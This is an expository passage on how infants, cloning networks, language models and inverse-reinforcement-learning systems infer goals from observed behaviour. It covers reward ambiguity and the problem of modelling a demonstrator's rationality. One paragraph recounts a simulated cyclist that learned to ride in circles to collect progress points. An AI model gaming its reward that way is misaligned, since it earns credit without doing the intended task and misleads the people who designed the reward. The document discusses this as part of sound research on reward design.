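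The table gives the percentage of correct comparisons reported in *Neural Reasoning About Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2023). The last two columns show results for later models.

| Task | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN | Video transformer | IRENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred object, not place | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 80.8 | 48.5 |
| Preference tied to one agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 |
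| Preferred object unreachable | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| Efficient path | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| Efficient and inefficient agents distinguished | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 34.1 | 85.7 |
| Key, no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 97.9 | 78.4 |
| Key, harmless barrier | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 91.9 | 52.4 |
| Key, blocking barrier | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 64.2 | 83.5 |

The first cloner did much worse than chance on the preference task because it had learned that the shape goes to a particular place. The other two early models mostly ignored the preference and predicted on about 70% of trials that the shape would go to the nearer object. Yet all three had learned their training tasks. On training-type episodes that Stojnić and colleagues had held back, the cloners' average error was about 0.8% of the maximum, although the second was noticeably worse than the first at predicting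 which of two objects a shape would choose. The first cloner in particular shows that a machine can copy accurately without learning that agents want objects.

In the preference task, the eight clips fit "it wants that object" and "it goes to that place" equally well, so the observer has to rely on prior knowledge or assumptions to choose between them. The training episodes gave some evidence for the first explanation, because the shapes chose the same object in varying places. But those objects were right next to the shapes, and the models failed to generalize to objects further away.

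The copying objective may not explain all of this. Gandhi and colleagues also trained a model by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded behaviour plus a reward, and based the reward on the agent's distance from its goal. This model did about as well as the models trained to copy actions. Information about the goal evidently wasn't enough to make this kind of network generalize, so its architecture or the narrow range of training films may have been the problem.

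The efficiency results are also hard to interpret. The early models predicted efficient paths very well, but Gandhi and colleagues found that they mostly did so even for shapes that had moved inefficiently before, and counted this as a failure. Stojnić and colleagues, using the infants' films and a different comparison, concluded that the models didn't expect efficiency from such shapes, and suggested that infants expect it from everyone by default. The infants' results for inefficient shapes weren't significant (p = 0.119), so nobody yet knows which answer is infant-like.

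Stojnić and colleagues compared the models' overall pattern of surprise with the infants' and found little resemblance. The cloners' errors were 0.32 and 0.49, and the frame predictor's was 0.30. A hypothetical model that assigned the same surprise to every ending had an error of only 0.14, partly because the infants showed no reliable difference on four of the six tasks.

### Later models, with and without built-in goals

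Alice Hein and Klaus Diepold's video transformer (2022) reached 80.8% on the preference task. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* reports that the model matched infants' responses more closely than the earlier networks did, but that its errors suggested it was relying on shortcuts. Its other scores support that suspicion, since it didn't tie preferences to particular agents and did worse than chance at distinguishing efficient agents from inefficient ones.

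Bortoletto and colleagues' model, IRENE, still learns by predicting the agent's next move, so it is a kind of cloner. They gave it a list of the things in each scene, with their types, colours, shapes, positions and spatial relations, so it never had to work out which shape was the agent. IRENE set new records on three of the five main tasks but performed at chance on the preference task.

This combination is odd, since IRENE could hardly tie preferences to particular agents without recognizing preferences. In the task with two agents, the objects appeared in many places during the eight clips, so IRENE may have recognized preferences in that task but failed to when object and place were correlated. It may also have responded to the novelty of the second agent, regardless of what that agent wanted. The results with the key suggest a patchy grasp of means and ends, because IRENE usually predicted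 that the agent would go to the key when a barrier was in the way but was near chance when the barrier did not block the way.

Bortoletto and colleagues also varied the training, and IRENE did best when trained on all four kinds of episode. Training on one kind didn't necessarily help with the test that most resembled it, and sometimes an apparently unrelated kind helped more. If the network were learning a general idea of preference from the episodes about preferences, we would expect those episodes to help most with the test of preferences.

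HBToM, a 2022 model, instead had a built-in assumption that agents have goals and pursue them more or less efficiently. It used Bayes' rule to estimate each agent's preferences and efficiency from the eight clips, and it achieved near-perfect accuracy on most of the tasks. Bortoletto and colleagues decline to compare it with their model because it makes strong assumptions and measures surprise in its own way, using classifiers trained on synthetic films similar to the test. That is a fair reason not to compare the scores directly, but the assumptions are still informative because the model that handled these films best was given the idea of a goal and didn't have to learn it by prediction.

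All these networks are small and were trained on little besides shapes moving around grids. The hidden-goal argument is more plausible for a machine that learns from millions of people pursuing very different aims.

### Language models as copiers of writers

A language model first learns much as a cloner does. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next *token* (a word or part of one), and its score is the log probability it gives to the token the author wrote.

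Text can reflect the goals of its author and of the people it describes. An author may want to sell a car, and a person in a story may search his pockets on the doorstep because he wants to get in. Knowing either goal helps to predict the next word. Jacob Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model that predicts text can therefore infer and represent properties of the likely author, including what that person believes and wants, and that these representations influence the text it produces. One of his examples was a 2017 network, trained only to predict the next character of product reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, although being pleased is much simpler than having a goal. Andreas acknowledged that the models of the time were error-prone.

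Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote rhyming couplets. They found that before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented possible words to end it, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". When they suppressed that activity, the model ended the line with a different rhyming word. This is good evidence that a network trained to produce one token at a time can represent an outcome in advance and choose words that lead to it. The experiment concerns the model's own writing, so it doesn't show that the model attributes such aims to people.

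Models have had mixed results on tests of whether they understand other people's minds. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (2024) found that models that process both pictures and text did well on questions about people's intentions but poorly on questions about how things look from someone else's position. Its questions about intentions used both animations from physics simulations and ambiguous everyday scenes. Everyday scenes are realistic, but a model may get the answer from the surroundings instead of the action, as with the tea table in the brain-scanning experiment.

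*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) shows that a high score can be misleading. It tested models on beliefs instead of goals, using stories in which a character held either a false belief or a true one. ChatGPT-4.0 and Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro answered 100% of the basic false-belief questions correctly, slightly more than the human participants, but models did poorly on the matching true-belief stories. The paper attributes this to the models relying too heavily on patterns learned from false-belief tests. A model that always answers as if the character has missed something will get every false-belief story right and every true-belief story wrong.

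Tests of whether a model understands goals need the same precaution. A model that has read about failed-attempt experiments could pass by always answering that the person wanted to succeed. To catch this, a test would have to include people who fail on purpose, such as a father who pretends he can't open a jar so that his daughter can have a turn.

### What copying text contributed

We also can't tell from a current model's scores how much it learned by copying text. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on examples of good answers, which is again behavioural cloning but with a narrower set of demonstrators. They then reward it for answers that people prefer or that pass some check. The model might have learned to track people's goals from the original text, or later, when developers rewarded it for giving users what they wanted.

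Max van Duijn and colleagues (2023) compared the stages of training by testing 11 models and children aged 7 to 10 on stories about mental states. Models that had only learned to predict text mostly failed, even with carefully designed prompts, while the best models with further training often beat the children. This suggests that the later training matters a lot, but it may have taught the models to answer questions more than to understand people. A model that only continues text may follow a question with another question, as if continuing a list of exam questions. The models tested are also old, and newer ones have learned from far more text.

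*MindZero* (2026) departs further from copying. In one of its tasks, a person in a grid world wants to bring together two blocks of particular colours, and the model must infer which two after seeing only part of the person's route. The training uses no labels for the person's goals. It treats every goal as equally likely beforehand and uses a planning program to estimate how likely the person's moves would be under each one. The model may still draw on what it knows from text, but much of what it learns about how goals relate to actions comes from the planner, whose designers already assumed that people act to get what they want.

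Researchers could isolate the contribution of text by testing models that have been trained only to copy it, and by measuring surprise instead of asking questions, as the infant experiments do. They could write stories in which a woman repeatedly walks past a near cup to fetch a red one further away, and then someone swaps the cups. The model would assign probabilities to two continuations, one in which she goes to the red cup and one in which she goes to its old place. The stories would need unfamiliar objects and settings, so that the model couldn't rely on what people usually do with cups. If the model favoured the red cup across many such stories, but not when a different woman came in, copying text would have been enough for it to learn that particular people want particular things.

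## How can a machine infer a goal from a demonstration?

A robot trained by behavioral cloning on the adult's failed pulls slips as often as he did. To get the dumbbell apart, a robot would have to use the pulls to infer what he was trying to do, then find its own way to do it. Inverse reinforcement learning is the best-known method for inferring the goal.

### Finding a reward that explains the behaviour

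Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The learner has a record of the demonstrator's behaviour and a model of the world that gives the probability of each next state after each action. It has to find a reward function under which that behaviour is the best available.

Let V(s) be the total reward that the demonstrator can expect from state s onwards, with later rewards counting for a little less. If rewards depend only on the state, his action a* is optimal when the states it leads to are, on average, worth at least as much as those any other action would lead to. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives this condition:

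Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

for every state s and every alternative action a, where the sums run over the possible next states s′.

Suppose that a pull separates the dumbbell one time in five, after which it stays apart, and that holding still leaves it joined. When the adult pulls, the condition becomes 0.2 V(apart) + 0.8 V(joined) ≥ V(joined), which means that "apart" is worth at least as much as "joined". The learner can infer this from failed pulls alone, as long as its model of the world allows for pulls sometimes succeeding.

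A reward of zero for everything also meets the condition, because pulling is then as good as anything else. Many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a problem Ng and Russell call degeneracy. They suggest choosing one that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest possible margin. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the widest margin for the dumbbell comes from giving "apart" 1 and "joined" 0. Linear programming, a standard optimization technique, can find such a reward efficiently. Two of Ng and Russell's algorithms require the demonstrator's whole policy, and a third needs only a finite set of recorded trajectories.

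A reward function is attractive because it can apply where the recorded actions don't. Motorway traffic is different every day, so a car that retraced an expert's path would soon hit something. A reward for making progress without collisions would still be useful.

### Allowing for mistakes

If the learner assumes that the demonstrator always acts optimally, one wrong turn is enough to rule out his real goal. A common remedy is to assume that people choose better actions more often, but not always. The probability that someone with goal g takes action a in state s is then

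P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_g(s, a′)),

where the sum covers all the available actions a′. Q_g(s, a) is the value of the action for that goal, including what the person can do afterwards. The constant β measures how reliably he picks the better action.

Suppose a man at a junction is going to either the café or the library. If he turns left, he will be five minutes from the café or eight from the library. If he turns right, he will be seven minutes from the café or six from the library. He loses one point for each minute he walks. With β = 1, a man going to the café turns left with probability 0.88, and a man going to the library turns left with probability 0.12. Seeing him turn left multiplies the odds that he is going to the café by about 7.4. With β = 0.5 it multiplies them by only 2.7, and with β = 0 he chooses at random, so the turn is no evidence of where he is going.

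To combine several actions, the learner uses Bayes' rule, as Csibra did for goals in general:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × P(a₂ | s₂, g) × …

The symbol ∝ means that the learner calculates the right-hand side for each goal and then scales the results so that they add up to 1. Researchers often call this method *inverse planning*, because the learner plans how to reach each candidate goal and then works backwards from what the person did to infer their goal.

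### Three slips and two possible goals

A robot watching the dumbbell demonstration might consider two goals: the adult wants to separate the toy, or he wants to slide his hand off the end. Suppose it has seen many people run their hands along objects and few take them apart, so it starts with odds of 1 to 4 on separation. Suppose also that a slip with visible effort has a probability of 0.3 if he wants the toy apart and 0.1 if he wants to slide his hand off, since sliding a hand off takes no effort. (All these numbers are invented.)

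Each effortful slip multiplies the odds that the goal is separation by 0.3/0.1 = 3. The odds rise from 1 to 4 at the start to 3 to 4 after one slip, 9 to 4 after two, and 27 to 4 after three. The probability has then risen from 20% to 87%, although the robot has never seen the toy come apart.

Multiplying by 3 each time assumes that the slips are independent given the goal. If the adult keeps the same bad grip, the second and third slips are weaker evidence than the first. The adult in Meltzoff's study missed in different ways, which is stronger evidence of a goal, because different misses around one target are hard to explain unless he was trying to hit it.

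The robot could give "separate it" a probability of 87% only because that goal was on its list from the start. If the list had contained only "slide the hand off", the robot would have given that goal 100%, however many slips it saw. The list also affects how confident the robot should be. Suppose a third goal, testing the toy's strength, starts out as likely as separation and makes effortful slips just as likely. After three slips, separation and testing would each have a probability of 47%, and more slips would never distinguish them.

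Bayes' rule doesn't explain where the goals come from, or how the observer knows that hands slip off smooth cubes three times in ten.

### Do people reason in this way?

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether such calculations predict people's judgements. Participants watched animated agents move through simple mazes containing objects the agents might be trying to reach. In one experiment, people judged an agent's goal as the film went on. In another they judged it in retrospect, and in a third they predicted what the agent would do next.

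In the model, an agent could move one square in any of eight directions or stay where it was. A straight step or a pause counted as one unit and a diagonal step as √2, and the count stopped when the agent reached its goal. The best plan had the lowest total, so it was the shortest route round the obstacles. Agents usually followed such a plan but sometimes deviated from it. Like the infants in Gergely and Csibra's theory, the model needed only the surroundings, the action and the goal, because its agents could see the whole maze.

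Baker and colleagues compared several assumptions about what a goal can be. Their example is a woman walking down a street who suddenly turns and runs the other way. If people keep one simple goal, her turn has to be an error. If goals can change, she may have changed her mind. If goals can have parts, she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be hurrying to the next thing. The researchers also tested a simple rule that inferred the goal from the agent's latest movements alone. This rule is the extreme case of the model with changing goals, because if the goal could be new at every moment, the agent's earlier movements would be no guide to its current goal.

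They concluded that people infer goals in an approximately rational way, at least in these mazes, and can think of goals in more than one form. An earlier version of the model, in *Bayesian Models of Human Action Understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005), also accounted qualitatively for several inferences that infants make before they can talk.

The fit is good evidence about which conclusions people reach, but weaker evidence about how they reach them. Baker and colleagues propose that people infer goals by running their own planning abilities in reverse. That would be a form of simulation, but of planning rather than movement. However, someone who simply knew that people take short routes would give much the same answers, as theory-theory would predict. The mazes also showed the possible goals, so they tested how people choose between goals more than how they come up with them.

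The 2009 paper suggests extending the model to infer whether something is an intentional agent. This could help explain why toddlers didn't complete the pulls that Meltzoff's machine failed to complete. If an observer thinks something is probably just a mechanism, the slipperiness of smooth plastic explains its slips better than any goal does.

### Learning what actions do by trying them

Engineers can tell a maze-solving program what each move does, but a child has to learn what her own actions do. In *A Bayesian model of imitation in infants and robots*, Rao, Shon and Meltzoff (2007) suggest that she learns this from experience. They divide Meltzoff and Moore's account of development into four stages: body babbling, copying body movements, copying actions on objects, and inferring intentions. They propose describing all four in terms of probability, partly so that robots can learn through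 the same stages in noisy surroundings.

Babbling gives the learner a *forward model*, which predicts the result of an action. If C is the current state, A an action and N the next state, the forward model is P(N | C, A). According to teaching slides from Texas A&M University, the model also uses P(A | C, G), the probability that someone with goal G would take that action. Combining the two gives the probability that a person with that goal would bring about the change the learner saw:

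P(N | C, G) = Σ P(N | C, A) P(A | C, G),

where the sum is over the possible actions.

This formula shows where the 0.3 in the dumbbell example might come from. Suppose a child has pulled hard at many smooth toys and her hand slipped three times in ten. If she assumes that someone who wants to pull the dumbbell apart will pull hard, she should expect his hand to slip about three times in ten as well. Suppose another child's toys all had rubber grips, so she thinks a hard pull ends in a slip only once in a hundred times. For her, each slip divides the odds that the adult wants to pull the dumbbell apart by ten. After three slips the odds have fallen from 1:4 to 1:4,000, and she concludes that he meant to let go.

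This makes the "like me" hypothesis testable. Before the failed-attempt test, researchers could let some toddlers play with slippery handles and others with handles that never slip. If toddlers use their own experience as a forward model of the adult, those who played with slippery handles should complete more of his failed pulls. Researchers would also need to check that the slippery toys had not simply made those children better at pulling things apart, for example by comparing the groups after a successful demonstration.

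A forward model based on one's own body can also mislead. A child whose small hands slip often may overestimate how often an adult's do, much as the toddlers with the trick cloth wrongly thought that the adult could see through her blindfold. According to the Texas A&M University slides, the observer may never know which action the demonstrator took, since she sees only the states before and after it. The slides also say that the model does not solve the problem of matching one body to another.

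*A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Chung, Friesen and colleagues, 2015) describes a later robot study that followed the same sequence. The robot first builds probabilistic models of its actions from its own experience, then uses them to interpret what people do. Chung and colleagues call this form of goal emulation "goal-based imitation" and contrast it with only following the path of the demonstrator's hand.

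### Recognizing actions with the machinery for performing them

A robot can also use its own control system to recognize what someone else is doing. *The Robot in the Crib* (Demiris and Meltzoff, 2008) compares infants with robots that do this using a program called HAMMER.

HAMMER consists of many pairs of models. In each pair, an *inverse model* takes the current state and a goal and produces the motor commands that should achieve the goal. A *forward model* then predicts the resulting state. When the robot acts, it sends the commands to its motors. When it watches someone, it feeds that person's state into all the inverse models at once and blocks their commands from reaching the motors. Each forward model predicts what the person will do next. The robot raises the confidence value of pairs that predict well, lowers it for the others, and finally selects the pair with the highest value.

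For instance, a robot might have one pair for lifting a cup and another for pushing it. When a person's hand closes round the handle and starts to rise, the lifting pair predicts the hand's next position well, while the pushing pair predicts that the hand will move forwards. The robot recognizes a lift because its own way of lifting would have produced the same movement.

The robot can learn the models by babbling. It sends random commands to its motors, records what happens, and learns to predict the results. It then inverts these associations to get rough inverse models. Infants may move less randomly. Demiris and Meltzoff point out that a baby who sees her hand drift past may repeat the movement until she can control it, apparently because she wants to master it.

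In 1997 Demiris and colleagues built a robotic head that copied a person's head movements. It was the first implementation of Meltzoff and Moore's active intermodal mapping on a robot, and its common code was posture, expressed as the angles of the head's joints. The robot showed that such a code can support imitation. But the engineers chose the code and programmed the robot to convert images into it, so the robot is not evidence about whether babies are born with one.

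HAMMER might have difficulty inferring the goal of the failed pulls on the dumbbell. A pair of models for separating the toy would predict the outward movement well, but its confidence would fall when the hand slipped. A pair for sliding a hand off the end would predict the slip better. To favor separation, the robot would need a forward model that predicted slips, or a reason to give less weight to errors at the end of an effortful movement. Demiris and Meltzoff acknowledge that robots still had difficulty adopting another's beliefs, desires and intentions. An earlier robot could adopt another robot's viewpoint and use only the inverse models that made sense from it, which is a much simpler task.

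### Letting a language model suggest the goals

More recent systems get their candidate goals from a model trained on large amounts of text and images. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025), such a model converts pictures and written descriptions into a formal description of a situation and the agent in it. A separate program then infers the agent's mental states by Bayesian inverse planning. The language model can take in information that is hard to see, such as a remark about the rules of an unfamiliar game, and the program uses it to interpret the agent's actions.

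Rational Inverse Reasoning, a 2025 method, applies the same division of labour to robots. It represents a person's intent as a short computer program listing goals, subgoals and constraints, such as "put the mug on the coaster and keep it upright". The robot infers this program from one or a few demonstrations, then makes its own plan to carry it out in a new scene.

The process starts by converting the demonstration into a record of which facts were true at each moment, such as whether the mug was on the coaster. A model that handles pictures and text proposes several programs that might explain the record. A planner then scores each one on three main considerations:

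- whether the demonstration actually satisfies the program;
- whether the person's plan was a sensible one for that goal, compared with other plans that would have worked;
- how surprising the details would be if the person had wanted something less specific.

Under the second consideration, a detour suggests an extra subgoal only if a more direct route was available. Gergely and Csibra's infants seem to follow this rule. The robot could use the third consideration to learn that the mug must stay upright. If most easy ways of moving a mug would tilt it, a person who keeps it upright probably means to. The planner has two versions of β, one for how well people choose a plan and the other for how well they carry it out. The robot scores the programs and returns the results to the language model, which revises its proposals and tries again.

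The researchers tested the method on 35 tasks in a simulated two-dimensional world. In one, the robot had to work out that the largest triangle belonged at the top right and the other triangles at the bottom left. Twenty-five tasks were mainly about where objects went, and ten also involved conditions or counting. The researchers mainly compared the method with a version in which the language model proposed and improved explanations without the planner's scores. The table gives the percentage of trials in which a robot following the inferred program did the right thing in a new scene.

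| Tasks and number of demonstrations | With planner's scores | Without planner's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial, one demonstration | 30 | 19 |
| Spatial, three demonstrations | 59 | 22 |
| Spatial with conditions or counting, three demonstrations | 24 | 14 |

With the planner's scores, the robot made much better use of extra demonstrations on the spatial tasks. The difference in the last row is less certain because it is only about 1.6 times its standard error. Given the same number of demonstrations and one guess each, people who watched the demonstrations and described the task in words understood it more often than the robot did. The robot matched them when it had five guesses and they still had one.

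The researchers also tested a real robot arm on four long sorting and tidying tasks. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset steered the arm, so the robot did not have to match a human hand to its own gripper. The system inferred the right program for three of the four tasks, with either one demonstration or three. Its plans for new scenes were correct 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, it never inferred a correct program, and only 10% of its plans were correct after three demonstrations. Four tasks are too few for a reliable estimate, but the difference is large. The percentages do not account for errors in carrying out the plans, when the arm sometimes missed or dropped objects.

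In its present form, this robot would fail the failed-attempt test. It assigns zero probability to any program that the demonstration doesn't satisfy, and none of the adult's three failed attempts satisfies "separate the dumbbell". The language model might well propose that program, but the planner would reject it. Toddlers do better because they can treat the end state they saw as different from the one the adult wanted.

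The method could allow for failure by giving slips a probability, as in the dumbbell calculation, instead of ruling them out. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did something similar in 2020 for mistakes in planning. Their model assumes that people plan a few steps, act, and then plan again, so they can reach a dead end while pursuing a sensible goal. An observer who makes this assumption can infer the goal even if the person never reaches it. The adult with the dumbbell had a good plan but a poor grip, so an observer would need a model of how people carry out their plans. An observer with the wrong model of people's mistakes can infer the wrong goal, and the ambiguity of rewards adds to the problem.

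### Where imitation enters

None of these methods requires the machine to copy the demonstrator before inferring his goal. The observer in Baker's model never moves. The robots in Chung and colleagues' work and in Rational Inverse Reasoning infer the goal first, then use it to decide what to do. Tomasello proposes the same order for children.

HAMMER comes closest to the constitutive claim. It recognizes an action by generating the commands for it without carrying them out. This is an inner counterpart of imitation, and the inference would not work without it. HAMMER shows that a machine can recognize actions by matching them to its own, but not that recognition has to work that way. Baker's planner infers simple goals in mazes without such matching.

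Babbling doesn't count as imitation either, because nobody else is involved. In the model of Rao and colleagues, a child could in principle learn by playing alone that hands slip, skip the two stages of copying, and still infer what the adult wanted. For imitation to play a causal role, it would have to teach her something that babbling doesn't. Demiris and Meltzoff suggest one possibility. By copying others, a robot can combine its basic movements into more complex ones, which it can then recognize in other people. A child who would never have thought of lighting a lamp with her head has a new forward model after trying it, and perhaps a new goal to consider when she next sees someone lean towards a lamp.

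The systems that use language models depend on copying less directly. The candidate goals they need for Bayes' rule come from a network that learned largely by predicting what people wrote. This is imitation in the engineers' sense, but of writers rather than the demonstrator. The network can generate the goal "keep the mug upright" because it has processed a great deal of text by people who want to avoid spilling coffee.

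*GRAIL* (2026) uses imitation learning more directly, to recognize an agent's goal from its behaviour. A simple way to do this is to clone a separate policy for each known goal, from people who had that goal, and see which policy makes a new person's actions most probable. The policy cloned from people who wanted to pull the toy dumbbell apart would slip as often as they did. Three effortful slips would then count as evidence that a new person wanted it apart, without any assumption that people act efficiently. Copying slips made the cloner a poor substitute for a toddler, but here it would help the machine infer the next person's goal. However, someone would first have to tell the machine which goal each demonstrator had.

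## When does a demonstration lead to the wrong goal, and what helps?

The robot that watched three slips could have confidently inferred the wrong goal, and then pursued it competently, if it had considered a different list of goals or had a worse estimate of how often hands slip. A learner can infer the wrong goal even when the demonstrator acts perfectly, because several goals can lead to the same actions. It can also make this mistake by misjudging how well the demonstrator turns his goals into actions.

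### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even if the learner knows that the demonstrator is rational, a constant reward explains whatever he does. If the learner rules out a constant reward, many other explanations remain.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a large family of them. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Then add

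γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′. Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number below 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Whatever Φ is, the best policy stays the same, because the additions cancel. Each move adds the potential of the state it leads to, and the next move takes it away again. In the long run only −Φ of the starting state is left over, and that is the same for every policy.

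Ng and colleagues were thinking of engineers who give a machine bonuses for making progress, which can teach it the wrong behaviour. One simulated cyclist earned points for riding towards its destination but lost none for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. A bonus based on a potential can't cause this, because a machine that circles back loses the points it gained.

For example, suppose a dumbbell always comes apart when pulled, the discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is 5 for holding the toy and 0 otherwise.

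| Move | Plain reward | Reward with potential added |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the toy up | 0 | 4.5 |
| Keep holding it | 0 | −0.5 |
| Pull it apart | 1 | −4 |

With either reward, picking up the toy and pulling it apart is worth 0.9 in total, and picking it up and holding it forever is worth 0. A rational agent would pull the toy apart either way, so no observer could tell from the agent's behaviour which reward it had.

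A less patient robot, with a discount factor of 0.5, still pulls the toy apart when given the plain reward. With the other reward, pulling is worth 2.5 in total and holding is worth 4, so it picks the toy up and never pulls. If the potential is larger, a much smaller change in the discount factor can have the same effect. With a potential of 101, lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.898 is enough.

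A similar problem arises when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a pull on the toy succeeds one time in five. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure averages 0.2 per pull, and so does a reward of −3 for success and 1 for failure, so both lead to the same behaviour with this toy. But if the robot gets rubber grippers and succeeds four times in five, the averages become 0.8 and −2.2, and a robot with the second reward won't pull.

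Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that these are the only two ambiguities left when the demonstrator chooses noisily, taking better actions more often to a degree set by the constant β. Both are harmless if the robot acts in the same environment as the demonstrator, with the same discount factor, since neither changes how any two policies compare. But after any change in the discount factor or in what actions lead to, reward functions that explained the demonstration equally well can differ by as much as 1 on Skalse and Abate's scale. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies alike.

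A perfect demonstrator leaves more ambiguity than a noisy one, because the rate of errors shows how strong a preference is. If a man at a junction always turns left, an observer learns only that left is better for him. If he turns left 88% of the time and β is 1, she can work out that left is worth two points more to him.

### Clumsy, or good at slipping?

The ambiguity gets much worse if the learner doesn't know how rational the demonstrator is. The same film could show an adult who wants to pull the dumbbell apart but has a poor grip, or one who wants his hand to slip off the end and is very good at faking the effort. In Meltzoff's experiment, the adult was slipping on purpose, so the toddlers who passed the test had inferred a goal that he was only pretending to have.

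Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns: the person's reward function, R, and their *planner*, p, which is everything that turns their goals into actions, including biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to recover both. This is like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say what they are. Any reward function could produce the observed behaviour if paired with the right planner.

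More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner knows what the person would do in every possible situation. If the adult slips off smooth handles but separates a dumbbell with rubber ones, the learner can rule out that he simply likes slipping. He could still be either a clumsy man who wanted to separate both dumbbells or a perfect planner whose goal is to slip off smooth handles and separate rubber ones. If the learner rules out no reward function, then whatever it does, there is one under which it loses at least half of the most it could possibly lose.

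That goal sounds contrived, and the obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Running a planner on a reward takes only a short extra step, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Several absurd explanations are almost that short:

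- The man wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever he wanted.
- At every moment he wants to do exactly what he does.
- At every moment he wants not to do what he does, and always chooses what he wants least.

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify the person's biases. For instance, thinking of an irrelevant number changes how much people offer for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of how a shopper makes decisions would have to include the size of each effect. But reversing an explanation takes almost no extra code. If "he wants the dumbbell apart and clumsily pursues that" fits the film, so does "he wants it whole and clumsily pursues the opposite of what he wants". The learner therefore can't use simplicity to decide whether to separate the dumbbell or protect it.

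The weaker part of the argument is the claim that sensible explanations are longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for it but don't prove it, and they have to assume a reasonable programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The problem of reversed goals doesn't depend on this claim.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't get these from behaviour alone. People judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree, so the two researchers infer that people must share some assumptions of this kind.

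Looking inside the demonstrator might also help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may want Bob to win, so that he likes her, and have judged from his confident manner that his hand is better. If Alice were a program, a reader might tell which it was from the code. But the reader would have to know that a variable called "probability of winning" really stood for that, and it is much harder to work out what the activity in a person's brain stands for.

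### A rationality model that is nearly right

Engineers generally avoid the problem by assuming that the demonstrator plans in a particular way, usually perfectly or with random errors. No simple model fits people exactly, so it matters in practice how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred goal.

Skalse and Abate find that the effect of a wrong assumption about the demonstrator depends on the error. A learner that uses the noisy model with the wrong β still ranks every policy correctly, because the mistake only rescales the reward. If the learner only needs to find the best policy, the noisy model works for any demonstrator who takes every action at least occasionally and the best one most often. The assumption of a perfect demonstrator is not robust to any error. None of the standard models is reliably robust to even a tiny error about the demonstrator's discount factor or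 the effects of his actions, and such an error can produce a reward function that is wrong by half the scale or more.

These are worst cases. In the dumbbell example, a tiny change in the discount factor mattered only because the potential was enormous, and few people would guess that someone had such a goal. Skalse and Abate likewise show that a small change in observed behaviour can lead to a large error, but note that their proof uses rewards close to zero everywhere, which real demonstrators are unlikely to have. A learner that considers only plausible goals should therefore do better than the theorems suggest, though it would be relying on a normative assumption.

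People's mistakes also follow patterns, which the noisy model ignores. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman (2016) considered someone who sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. If this happens every week, a learner that expects only random errors will conclude that he prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues built a model of a planner who overvalues whatever is close at hand, which could explain such choices as temptation. People who saw the same choices often explained them the same way.

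In simulations by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan (2021), a learner that treated a person's systematic bias as random error sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess about the reward. But when the learner modelled the bias correctly, a biased person could reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one.

The learner needs an accurate model of how the demonstrator turns goals into actions. Engineers can build in biases that psychologists have measured, or try to learn the model from data. Skalse and Abate report that Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning it and ran into considerable practical difficulties. Learning is much easier with examples in which the goal is already known, and children have such examples in their own behaviour because they know what they were trying to do.

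### Using oneself as the model

When a child's hand slips as she strains to open a stuck lid, she knows what she was trying to do as well as what happened. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is about observers who have only behaviour to go on, so it doesn't apply to a child interpreting her own actions. If she assumes that other people's goals turn into actions roughly as hers do, she can interpret an adult's slips as failed attempts. This assumption, which the "like me" hypothesis attributes to children, is the sort that Armstrong and Mindermann say people must share, because it leaves one planner, or way of turning goals into actions, to consider instead of an unlimited number.

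Nothing in the adult's behaviour shows that the assumption is true, but it is reasonable between members of the same species, who have similar bodies. A child's knowledge of her own goals isn't perfect either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people judge their own values, and that people overlook their own biases. These errors matter more for complicated values than for a simple goal such as taking off a lid.

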